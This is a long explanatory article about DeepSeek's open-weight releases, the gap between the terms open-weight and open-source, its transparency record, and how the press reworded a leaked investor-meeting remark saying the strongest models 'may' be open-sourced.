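# DeepSeek's statement that its strongest AI models will stay open source

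## What an open model is, and what DeepSeek is

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng, who also runs a quantitative trading fund, founded it in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. DeepSeek also sells access, but it puts its models online for anyone to download. In July 2026 the press reported that Liang had told investors the company would probably keep doing this with its strongest future models. The reports were based on a leaked transcript of a meeting in May, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. The value of such a promise depends partly on what DeepSeek releases, which is less than the term "open source" suggests but enough that the company cannot take a model back once it is released.

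### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. They are part of a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one result in the chain affects the next.

Training is the search for good values for the model's weights. DeepSeek describes two steps in *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. In pre-training, developers run a huge amount of text through the network and have it repeatedly predict what comes next. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. In "optimization training", developers continue with a much smaller set of questions and answers, some of them meant to make the model behave safely. After that, the weights stay fixed.

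Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The model takes in the user's text, calculates which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to follow, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It doesn't look anything up in the training text, which isn't kept with the model.

The model card for V4, the family that DeepSeek (2026) released in April 2026, lists 1.6 trillion weights for the larger version, V4-Pro, and 285 billion for the smaller V4-Flash. Processing each token uses only 49 billion of those weights in V4-Pro and 13 billion in V4-Flash, so inference costs far less than the totals suggest. Whoever runs the model pays for inference on every request, but not for training, which the developer has already paid for.

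### Through an API, or as a download

People can use a closed model only through its owner's app or API. An API (application programming interface) is a paid connection that lets other software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The customer opens an account, usually pays in advance, and receives a secret key to attach to each request. The provider sends back the model's answer, but the weights stay on its servers.

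An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. That is the definition in use among specialists, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that publishing the weights alone is enough to meet it. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models itself.)

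DeepSeek offers V4 both ways, so readers can compare the two arrangements for the same model. API customers depend on DeepSeek for access. DeepSeek's general terms of March 2026 grant users a "revocable, non-transferable, and non-exclusive right" to use its services, forbid many uses, and let the company review what users do and filter risky content. Under separate terms for API customers, DeepSeek can change its prices, suspend or end services, and close the account of a customer who breaks the rules, without giving warning. DeepSeek stores users' inputs in China, according to its privacy policy.

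API customers also depend on DeepSeek in practice, beyond the legal terms. In February 2025, with its servers overloaded by a rush of new users, DeepSeek stopped API customers from adding money to their accounts, as Reuters reported in *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025). A business that had built a product on the API could spend only its remaining balance until top-ups resumed.

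Anyone who downloads V4-Pro from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish models, gets a folder containing dozens of 13.9-gigabyte weight files and some code for running them. The model's page lists the commands that start it on one's own server. Once running, the model accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so software written for a closed model can switch to it with little change.

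The MIT licence alone governs this download. It is a short text that allows use, change and resale with almost no conditions beyond keeping the copyright notice. Unlike DeepSeek's terms of service, it has no list of forbidden uses.

### Why "open-weight" is the more exact term

In ordinary software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. Programmers write source code, other software translates it into a form computers can run, and an open-source project publishes the source code so that others can change the program the way its makers would. A model has no obvious equivalent to source code, because nobody writes the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, therefore had to decide what someone would need to modify an AI system properly.

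Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". All of it must come on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. The table compares these requirements with the looser ones for open weights and with what DeepSeek lists among its releases.

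| Part of a release | Needed for "open-weight" | Needed for "open source" in the strict sense | DeepSeek's V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Any that permits public download | One that lets anyone use, study, modify and share | MIT |
| Technical report | No | Not as such | Yes |
| Code for running the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code for training it | No | Yes, in full | Not listed |
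| Training data | No | Full description, plus the data that can lawfully be shared | General description only |

The last row is the one people argue about. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative says developers may withhold training data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. Popular accounts often give a stricter rule, that a truly open model must come with its training data. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, comes close to this when he calls the data a key element of the definition. Critics wanted the Initiative to require all of the data, arguing that outsiders cannot otherwise reproduce a model or check it for hidden flaws. The Initiative replied that so strict a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, since so much useful data has copyright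 or privacy restrictions.

DeepSeek does not meet even the softer rule. The V4 model card describes the pre-training data as publicly available internet text and datasets licensed from other companies, but names none of them. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades AI companies on what they disclose, had earlier examined DeepSeek more closely. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which draws mainly on papers about the R1 model of January 2025, gives the company zero on each of the first ten indicators. These cover details such as which public datasets it used, what its web crawler is called, and from whom it licensed data. DeepSeek did earn points for explaining how it generated artificial training data and how it filtered the data it collected.

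This is normal for the industry. When volunteers tested existing systems against the Open Source Initiative's definition, those that passed were mostly research projects, such as Pythia and OLMo, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. DeepSeek is not on the volunteers' published lists, but it could not have passed because it has not released its full training code or a proper account of its training data.

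DeepSeek nonetheless calls its models open source, and so do most journalists. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) reported that the company described V4 as the most powerful "open-source" platform. In DeepSeek's statements and in news about the company, the phrase means open weights. The usage is partly defensible because the MIT licence is an open-source licence, but the licence covers only what DeepSeek chose to publish.

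The difference doesn't matter much to someone who wants to run the model, adapt it or build a business on it. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know where a bias came from. The Open Source Initiative argues that open weights limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". That seems too harsh for DeepSeek, which also publishes "base" versions of V4 without the optimization training, so that others can do that step their own way. But no one can rebuild V4 from what DeepSeek has released, let alone build its successor. People who rely on these models can keep what they have downloaded, but they depend on DeepSeek to release anything better.

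### What the downloader gains and the developer gives up

The most obvious benefit is privacy. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines, offline if necessary, so nothing its staff type reaches China or anywhere else. A downloaded copy also keeps working unchanged for as long as its owner has the hardware, whereas an API provider can suddenly replace a model with a new version or withdraw it from a country.

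A user who has the weights can also train the model further on other material, which is called fine-tuning, to make it better at a regional language or a specialist job. Researchers can examine the calculations inside the network, which some kinds of safety research require and an API doesn't allow.

The same access lets people remove the safeguards. Guardrails, the filters that block harmful requests or answers, are separate programs on the provider's servers, so they are not included with downloaded weights. A model's trained habit of refusing certain requests is in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it, even by accident. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals. Someone who has removed the refusals can also share the altered copy with everyone else. How serious the resulting dangers are for models as strong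 as those of 2026 is a large, separate question.

Anyone can download an open model, but running one the size of V4-Pro takes a rack of expensive processors. Tse and colleagues think that at the frontier (among the most capable models of the day), misuse through downloaded weights is mainly a matter for well-resourced actors. Legitimate users face the same obstacle, and many of them rent the model from a company that has the hardware. Because the model is open, they can choose which company to rent it from.

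A company can open a closed model at any time, but the decision is permanent because copies spread to machines the company doesn't know about. This inability to withdraw the model is the developer's largest loss. If the developer finds a flaw after release, it can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. DeepSeek can watch for abuse on its own servers and shut accounts, but it can't see how people use private copies or ensure that the output is labelled as AI-generated.

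DeepSeek also gives up exclusive sales of its model. The chipmaker NVIDIA offered V4-Pro through its own API as a trial service, starting, by NVIDIA's account, on the day the model appeared on Hugging Face. The MIT licence allowed NVIDIA to do this without paying DeepSeek or asking permission. DeepSeek therefore competes for API customers with companies that sell DeepSeek's own model and have no training costs to recover.

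### DeepSeek

For DeepSeek's first three years, its money came largely from High-Flyer, a fund that Liang started in 2015 and that trades using mathematical models run on computers. *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价*, a profile of Liang in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊, 2026), describes how DeepSeek grew out of the fund. Around 2020, High-Flyer spent nearly 200 million yuan on a computing cluster for training neural networks. Two years later it spent about a billion yuan more on a second cluster with some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, at a time when few Chinese companies outside the internet giants owned anything comparable. Liang later attributed this more to curiosity about what AI could do than to any business plan. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a separate AI research company, and DeepSeek completed its registration that July.

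Liang talked to venture capitalists early on. He said they wanted products soon and a way to cash out, which clashed with putting research first. So DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, and before then no outside shareholder could ask why it gave its main product away. High-Flyer was one of its funders and supplied the research budget. Liang said the fund's charitable budget, several hundred million yuan a year, could also go into research if necessary. One AI practitioner, speaking anonymously to the magazine, thought High-Flyer's steady income was ample for training the models.

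DeepSeek's own income comes from the API. The chatbot app seems to earn nothing directly, since DeepSeek notes in its privacy policy that its collection of payment data does not apply to the app. The company presents its purpose as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, rather than either product. On its Hugging Face page, it describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". When it announced in June 2026 that it would at least double the size of every department, it told applicants that humanity was "on the eve of AGI", according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*.

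News reports differ on whether DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, as Yicai Global reports, or in Beijing. DeepSeek's own documents suggest Hangzhou. Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. owns and operates the services and controls the personal data, and the location of its registered office determines which court hears a dispute. The confusion is understandable because a sister company, Beijing DeepSeek, jointly owns the API platform, and the contact address for API customers is in Beijing's Haidian district. The company has had offices in both cities since its first year, and Liang has often travelled between them.

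## 2023 to April 2026: how DeepSeek came to release its best models

By the time Liang spoke to investors in 2026, DeepSeek had been giving its models away for two and a half years. He had explained the policy at length in two interviews with Waves (暗涌), part of the Chinese business publisher 36Kr. According to China Newsweek, he has given no interviews since R1 made the company famous in early 2025. The best evidence for his later intentions is therefore those two interviews and DeepSeek's releases.

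### Liang's two interviews

Liang gave the first interview in May 2023, before DeepSeek had a model to release. When Yu Lili asked him about the business model in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said the current thinking was to share most of the training results publicly and combine this with some commercial activity. He wanted even small apps to have cheap access to large models, and he didn't want a few companies to monopolise the technology. He said the big firms might tie their models to their own platforms, "while ours are open".

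This was a loose commitment, because it covered only "most" of the results and Liang was describing an idea he had at the time. He also said he probably couldn't find any commercial reason for the research, and compared it to programmers coming home tired and still contributing code to open-source projects.

Liang was firmer in July 2024. DeepSeek had by then released V2, whose new design made it very cheap to run, and an interviewer asked him how a company could protect itself if it published such inventions for anyone to copy. In the interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates in full, Liang argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that had learned by doing the work and could produce the next invention. In his view, such a team loses nothing by publishing, and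 publishing helps to attract its members because engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also hoped that other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models, which would leave DeepSeek free to do research.

In the same interview, he told Waves that there are no secrets in technology but that copying takes time and money, which he said is why Nvidia's lead in chips remains wide. DeepSeek's published weights and papers save its rivals some of that time and money, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing.

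The interviewer then pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and later closed, and asked if DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied, adding that having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important. He put no time limit on this. That looks deliberate, because when asked next about raising money, he said only that DeepSeek had no plans "in the short term", and two years later it did raise some.

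Still, Liang's reason for staying open was that the ecosystem should come first, which leaves room for other priorities later. He also did not promise to release the strongest model or every model, although ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview credits DeepSeek with a commitment to open-source "all of its models".

### The releases, from V2 to V4

DeepSeek published its first models, one for programming and one for general use, in November 2023. V2 followed in May 2024 and was the first to worry competitors. A language model writing an answer stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, and with long texts these take up a lot of expensive memory. V2 compresses them with a design called multi-head latent attention, which needs between 5 and 13 per cent of the memory the usual method uses. This let DeepSeek charge about 1 yuan per million tokens, which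 Waves put at roughly a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices in response. Liang said the reaction surprised him, and that DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price.

The table lists the main releases up to April 2026. DeepSeek withheld the training data and the complete training code every time.

| Release | Total weights | Licence on the weights | Published alongside | DeepSeek's strongest model that day? |
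|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, May 2024 | 236 billion | DeepSeek's own | Technical report, code for running it | Yes |
| V3, 26 December 2024 | 671 billion | DeepSeek's own; MIT from the March 2025 update | 53-page technical report, code for running it | For general use, yes; a preview in the chat app was better at reasoning |
| R1, 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | MIT | Paper on the training method, six smaller models | Yes |
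| Code releases, February 2025 | None | MIT (for the code) | Tools for training and running models | Not a model |
| V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, 1 December 2025 | 685 billion each | MIT | Technical report | Yes: V3.2 for general use, Speciale for reasoning |
| V4 preview, 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (V4-Pro) | MIT | Technical report, base versions, code for running it | Yes |

V3.2 is effectively the same size as V3. Its figure of 685 billion weights includes an add-on module of 14 billion. V3 also has this module, but its usual figure of 671 billion excludes it.

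DeepSeek's licences became looser over time. For V2 and V3, it put its code under the MIT licence but wrote a separate licence for the weights. That licence allowed commercial use but banned a list of uses, including any military use, and required anyone who passed on a modified version to pass on the bans too. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, without these restrictions, and stated that others could use R1's answers to train their own models (distillation). Two months later, it released an updated V3 under the MIT licence too. DeepSeek now says its general practice is to release all its weights under the MIT licence, which is accurate from R1 onwards but not for the original V2 and V3.

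In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek published some of the software it uses to train and run its models. One tool speeds up V2's compressed attention on Nvidia chips, and another does fast arithmetic with low-precision numbers. Others pass data between processors, schedule their work so that fewer sit idle, and store huge files across many machines. Publishing these tools gave away part of DeepSeek's cost advantage, because they help other companies run its models cheaply, including those that compete with it for API customers.

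DeepSeek updated its models several times between the big releases. Its *Change Log* (2026) lists an update to V3 in March 2025, one to R1 in May, V3.1 in August and two further versions in September. DeepSeek replaced the models behind one or both of its API names, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", while customers kept using the same names. The updates were also open. For example, TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1-Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) reported that September's V3.1-Terminus was available through the app, through the API and as a download.

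The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4* that V4-Pro was more than twice the size of V3.2. He believed it was the largest open-weight model yet, larger than another Chinese developer's Kimi K2.6, which has 1.1 trillion weights. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek calls the base version of V4-Pro the strongest foundation model it has produced. On LongBench-V2, which tests how well models handle long documents, that version scored 51.5, against 40.2 for the base version of V3.2.

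Willison described V4 in his headline as "almost on the frontier". DeepSeek had regularly released its own best model, but others, mostly American companies with closed models, still had better ones. Up to April 2026 it had not had to decide whether to give away a model that clearly led the world, so its record is limited evidence of what it would do with one.

### Whether DeepSeek kept a stronger model to itself

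DeepSeek nearly always let people download the general-purpose models it sold. The two cases that need a closer look both involve reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

In November 2024 DeepSeek made R1-Lite-Preview available on its chat website. It did not release an API or weights, but said both would come later. When V3 appeared in December, R1-Lite-Preview was still better at competition mathematics, so for a few weeks DeepSeek's best reasoning model was not open. DeepSeek never published the preview's weights and instead released the full R1 on 20 January 2025.

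V3's technical report also shows that DeepSeek had a version of R1 in-house while it was finishing V3. According to passages quoted by Stanford CRFM, the company used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to generate reasoning examples for V3's training. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3, but outsiders know about the internal model only because the company disclosed it. They can check that DeepSeek publishes the models it sells, but not whether it has a better one that it neither sells nor publishes. They also can't check the claim that V4-Pro is its strongest model, because the V4 report compares it only with models already released.

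The other case, V3.2-Speciale, looks at first like an API-only model because DeepSeek offered it through a temporary API address that expired after two weeks, on 15 December 2025. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes it as a high-compute variant that surpasses OpenAI's GPT-5, and rates the standard V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5. Speciale couldn't use outside tools such as web search, so it was less useful for everyday work than the standard model.

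But DeepSeek had published the weights on the first day. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Willison, 2025) lists both versions as downloads under the MIT licence. When DeepSeek switched off its own API for Speciale, its strongest reasoning model at the end of 2025, people who had the weights could carry on using it.

The longest delay on record is the two months between R1-Lite-Preview and R1, when the preview model was available only in the chat app. Minor updates may have had shorter delays, since the change log gives dates for the API but not for the downloads.

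### Why R1 changed opinion abroad

Specialists had noticed DeepSeek well before R1. After V2 came out in May 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had managed to hire some "inscrutable wizards", and predicted that Chinese models would become a force, as Chinese drones and electric cars had. Liang told Waves that V2 was quite ordinary by the standards of American innovation and surprised people because a Chinese company had made it.

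R1 also reached the general public. Fortune (2025) reported that within two weeks of its release, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's store. China Newsweek puts the app's daily users above 20 million a week after the release and above 45 million at the end of the month, when they peaked. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a reposted Reuters profile, links DeepSeek's assistant to a worldwide selloff in technology shares.

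Part of the explanation is that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, introduced only the previous autumn, and showed users its intermediate steps, which OpenAI had hidden in o1. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo singled out both points, along with R1's low cost, in an interview with the newspaper Liberation Daily, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But he was careful not to rank R1 with the transformer, the network design that made today's language models possible.

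DeepSeek also explained the fairly simple method it had used to make R1. In an experiment called R1-Zero, the researchers gave the base version of V3 problems whose answers a program could check, and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to favour correct answers. The model learned to reason, but its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To address this in R1, they first trained the same base model on a few thousand readable worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning. They had the resulting model write many more solutions, kept the good ones, and added examples of ordinary writing and factual answers, for a total of about 800,000 examples. They then retrained the base model on this collection and finished with another round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests.

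This took about 80 hours for R1 and 198 hours for R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800, a weaker version of its best chip, to comply with American export rules. Liang had told Waves that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money, so R1 also raised doubts about how much those bans achieved.

V3's training cost attracted the most attention and caused the most confusion. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, put it at $5.576 million, compared with $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's final training by a rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries, failed attempts and earlier experiments, and DeepSeek has never disclosed how much computing those attempts and experiments took. DeepSeek also used High-Flyer's chip clusters, which had cost far more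 than $5.576 million. ChinaTalk quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer processors, while DeepSeek acknowledged 10,000 older ones. The $5.576 million may well be right for one training run, but building a company that can do such a run costs far more.

All this was harder to dismiss because R1 was open. Sceptics could download the model, test it on their own problems and read how DeepSeek had trained it, and competitors could start using it the same day. If R1 had been closed, people would have had to take much more on trust from an unfamiliar Chinese company.

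### What DeepSeek didn't publish

DeepSeek has published a good deal about its methods but very little about its data. It said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code than for V2. It did not disclose what proportion came from each language or type of source. No outside organisation is known to have had access to the data.

This leaves open how much DeepSeek's models learned from its competitors' models. In material published with its R1 paper, the company acknowledged that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It added that it had not deliberately included such answers in the final phase of pre-training. Without the training data, outsiders can't tell how many of these answers it contained or whether they affected the model.

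This secrecy is one reason DeepSeek scored only 32 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly comparison of AI developers. Researchers from Stanford and other universities published it in December 2025. The average for the 13 companies was 41. IBM came first with 95, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The index measures how much a company tells the public about its main model, which in DeepSeek's case was R1, not how good or safe the model is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards,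 such as how many people use the model, how the company enforces its rules, and whether it reports serious incidents.

Publishing the weights helps with only some of these, so a company can be open and still score badly. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a company transparent only if it discloses significant information about its practices. The five open developers in the index scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but only because IBM and AI21 Labs raised the open group's average. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, whose main models were closed, averaged about 40, based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues report.

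DeepSeek earned most of its points through its technical papers. It met 5 of the 20 indicators on data, but did better on computing, where it had reported the number and type of its chips, who owned them, and how long the training took. It earned no points for energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

The score probably makes DeepSeek look somewhat more secretive than it is. It was one of six companies for which the researchers had to gather the information themselves, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The marking was also strict. DeepSeek got no point for disclosing the total computation in its final training run because it had published chip-hours instead of the number of operations, although the assessors noted that anyone could estimate the operations from the chip-hours. The assessors had no comparable figures for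 the training data, so more generous marking would have added little to that part of the score.

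## May to July 2026: what Liang said, and how it was reported

In 2024 Liang said DeepSeek would not become closed source, but he did not mention its strongest models. He did mention them in May 2026, at a private meeting with people about to invest in DeepSeek, though he was less firm about keeping them open. A leaked transcript made the remark public two months later. Some journalists reported that the strongest models "may" stay open source, and others that they "will".

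### The meeting

DeepSeek held the meeting online during its first round of outside funding. The Chinese outlet Elsewhere (别处发生) gave an early account of it. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu Jing, 2026) put the meeting in mid-May, when DeepSeek had mostly settled who would invest. Each institution got two places, and most of the investors had never met Liang. He spoke first and then took questions, and the meeting lasted about four hours. One corporate investor introduced himself at length and asked three long questions. Liang answered two but had by then forgotten the third.

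That account appeared on 18 June, five weeks before the transcript. The South China Morning Post published a similar one at about the same time. In *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, Jiang and Chen quoted a source who said Liang had met investors online in May and told them DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and nothing else. Liu Jing reported almost the same remark. These reports are good evidence that the meeting took place, and the date on the leaked file, 20 May, roughly fits them.

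Some of the July coverage got the timing wrong. Reuters described the meeting as recent. A Hangzhou newspaper report, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (Lin Sinan 林司楠, 2026), placed it in DeepSeek's second funding round, which began only after the first had closed in June. Readers could easily have taken Liang's two-month-old words for a sales pitch to new investors.

During the first round, Bloomberg had already reported that Liang was telling prospective investors much the same thing. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* summarised the message as a plan to keep releasing open-source models instead of chasing quick revenue. The transcript added the word "strongest", which matters because a company can release open-source models while keeping its best one closed, as several American developers have done.

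### The leak

At 23:33 on 22 July, the publication elsewhere released 52 of Liang's remarks under the title *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). It had spent a month collecting them from several sources and warned that some wording might differ slightly from the original. The introduction lists closing the models among the many things Liang said no to. The 52 remarks do not include the one about the strongest models.

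The full text came out almost immediately. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* says a PDF "claiming to be the transcript" began circulating on the Chinese internet overnight, and Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the leak to 23 July. At 10:50 that morning, the business site Huxiu (虎嗅) published the text as *来自微信群的"梁文锋谈话实录"（全文）* (2026), a "record of Liang Wenfeng's talk" from a group on the messaging app WeChat.

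Yicai, a state-owned financial news organisation, followed just after two in the afternoon. Its story, *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* by Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), summarised a transcript of more than 34,000 characters that Liu had obtained. Reuters then reported Yicai's story in English, and newspapers elsewhere in Asia reprinted the Reuters report, including Pakistan's Express Tribune, as *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), and The Standard in Hong Kong. Their readers saw an English summary of a Chinese summary of a software-generated transcript of what Liang said.

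The story also spread through the technology site IT Home, which wrote a report based on elsewhere's collection. The finance site JRJ had reprinted that report by nine that morning as *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (金融界, 2026). In the afternoon, *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) summarised IT Home's report for TechNode and included a plan to keep the strongest models open. Since elsewhere's collection has no such remark, someone along this route either took it from the full transcript or inferred it from a different remark about DeepSeek releasing the same models it runs.

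Not every outlet treated openness as the main news. Trivium China led with China's shortage of computing power. Bloomberg's account of the fuss mentioned Liang's comments on Nvidia chips and on China's lag behind the United States. *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, was mostly about Liang's philosophy of restraint.

*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported for Bloomberg on 25 July that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. DeepSeek later resumed the round, and *半年融资1500亿元，"技术理想主义者"梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (Kong Yuexin, 孔月昕, 2026) cited reports in October that it was oversubscribed at 100 billion yuan.

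### How far to trust the transcript

DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript or, as far as anyone has reported, disowned it. Yicai asked the company about it but received no answer before publication. DeepSeek also did not answer Bloomberg's emailed questions, and Bloomberg said it had not verified the text.

Huxiu warned above its copy that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI had then tidied it, without marking who was speaking. Huxiu had not heard the original recording and told readers to expect mistakes in names, numbers and phrasing.

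The text has obvious mistakes. It starts in the middle of a sentence. Liang appears to discuss the price of "V3.2 Flash", but DeepSeek's Flash model belongs to the V4 family. He also appears to tell a story about a model called "DDCP", which matches none of the company's releases.

A more serious error reverses Liang's meaning on open source, the subject for which people now quote the transcript. In a passage on restraint as a strategy, he seems to say that *not* open-sourcing (不开源) can be seen as a concession to others. This makes no sense, because he goes on to say how happy the concession makes his staff and the rest of the industry. In elsewhere's version, he says that open source is the concession. The software probably got a syllable wrong, or Liang began with "no" and the comma after it was left out.

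The length is also a little suspicious. 34,000 characters over nearly four hours is roughly 145 a minute, which is slow for spoken Mandarin. Liu Jing described Liang as someone who doesn't speak fast, and there may have been long pauses, but the AI editing could also have cut a lot.

Still, there are good reasons to think the transcript comes from the real meeting. In June, before it was public, Liu Jing quoted Liang as preferring the story of ordinary people who do something extraordinary, and the transcript contains nearly the same words. A forger could have copied that line from the June article, but would also have had to invent hours of technical and commercial detail. Fan and Li's sources, who knew about the funding talks, also treated the comments as Liang's own.

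The transcript is thus decent evidence of what Liang thinks, but weak evidence of his exact words. Even careful listeners changed details as they passed his remarks on. In June, elsewhere reported that he imagined AGI making up 20 per cent of GDP, and in July that he imagined AI making up 10 per cent. He may have used both figures during the four hours, or someone may have misremembered one. Such differences hardly matter for most of what he said. They matter more for the remark about the strongest models, because people want to know how sure he was, and that depends on a word or two.

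### From "may" to "will"

In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's strongest future models "可能也是会开源的", which is close to "may also be open-sourced" word for word. The first word, 可能 (*kěnéng*), can mean "may", "might" or "perhaps". The rest of the phrase suggests they will be, so "will probably be open too" is also a fair translation.

The firmest version in the coverage comes from Turkey. DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek en iyi modellerini açık kaynak tutmaya devam edecek* presents the remark as a settled decision in both its headline and its summary. The table compares the main versions.

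| Version | Original wording | In English | Doubt about whether DeepSeek will do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked transcript | 可能也是会开源的 | may also be open-sourced | Clear |
| Huxiu's summary of the transcript | 未来最强模型也会开源 | the strongest future models will also be open-sourced | None |
| Yicai | 大概率也还是会开源 | will very probably still be open-sourced too | Slight |
| Reuters | likely to keep its most advanced models open-source | (same) | Some |
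| The Express Tribune's line under the headline | may keep its most advanced AI models open-source | (same) | Clear |
| Li, for TechNode | reportedly plans to keep its strongest models open source | (same) | None |
| DonanımHaber | en üst modellerini açık kaynak tutmaya devam edecek | will continue to keep its top models open source | None |

The wording first changed in Chinese. Yicai paraphrased Liang using 大概率, which literally means "high probability" and is stronger than 可能. It used no quotation marks, so it did not misquote him, but it made him sound surer. Reuters then fairly translated Yicai's word as "likely". The Express Tribune's editors wrote "may" above the Reuters text. Their word is closer to the transcript than Reuters's "likely".

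Chinese coverage was also the first to drop the hedge. The summary that Huxiu published with the transcript states without qualification that the strongest models "will" be open. Readers would have seen that line before the warning that the text was unreliable. TechNode's "reportedly" expresses doubt about whether Liang said this, not about whether DeepSeek will do it. DonanımHaber dropped both kinds of doubt.

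The hedge 可能 ("may") could be a habit of speech, because Liang uses the word constantly. In the same transcript he says that AI may take a tenth of GDP, that each employee may understand the company's vision differently, and that the prizes companies are fighting over now may all be sesame seeds compared with the watermelon to come. His tone is elsewhere described as leaving room for doubt most of the time.

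But Liang can also be blunt. He said that he would definitely achieve AGI if he could keep his team stable, and in 2024 he said without qualification that DeepSeek would not change to closed source. His wording about the strongest models was softer, whether or not he intended it to be. The most natural reading is that he expected to release them but was not promising to. The word "likely" conveys this well enough, unlike "will continue".

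DonanımHaber's headline also begins with a phrase meaning "It could put the Americans in difficulty", and its summary adds that the news won't much please DeepSeek's Western rivals. Neither idea is in Yicai's report of the remark. Reuters came closest, saying in a background paragraph that V3 and R1 had challenged assumptions about China's ability to compete with American AI companies, but it did not present the new remark as a threat to those companies.

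Liang did say at the meeting that he wanted to shrink the American lead to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the computing power. But he gave other reasons for openness, and on that subject he compared DeepSeek with a Chinese company. He also said that DeepSeek didn't want to become the opponent of any internet company and would gladly help Chinese competitors such as Alibaba and Moonshot do better. The Turkish editors therefore added the contest with the West themselves. They may have been right that American companies had something to worry about, but that depends on DeepSeek's later models and prices, and Liang's remark is not evidence for it. DonanımHaber may also have been the only Turkish outlet to cover the story, so its headline is a poor guide to how the Turkish press saw it.

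### The same model for everyone, and Zhipu's reluctance

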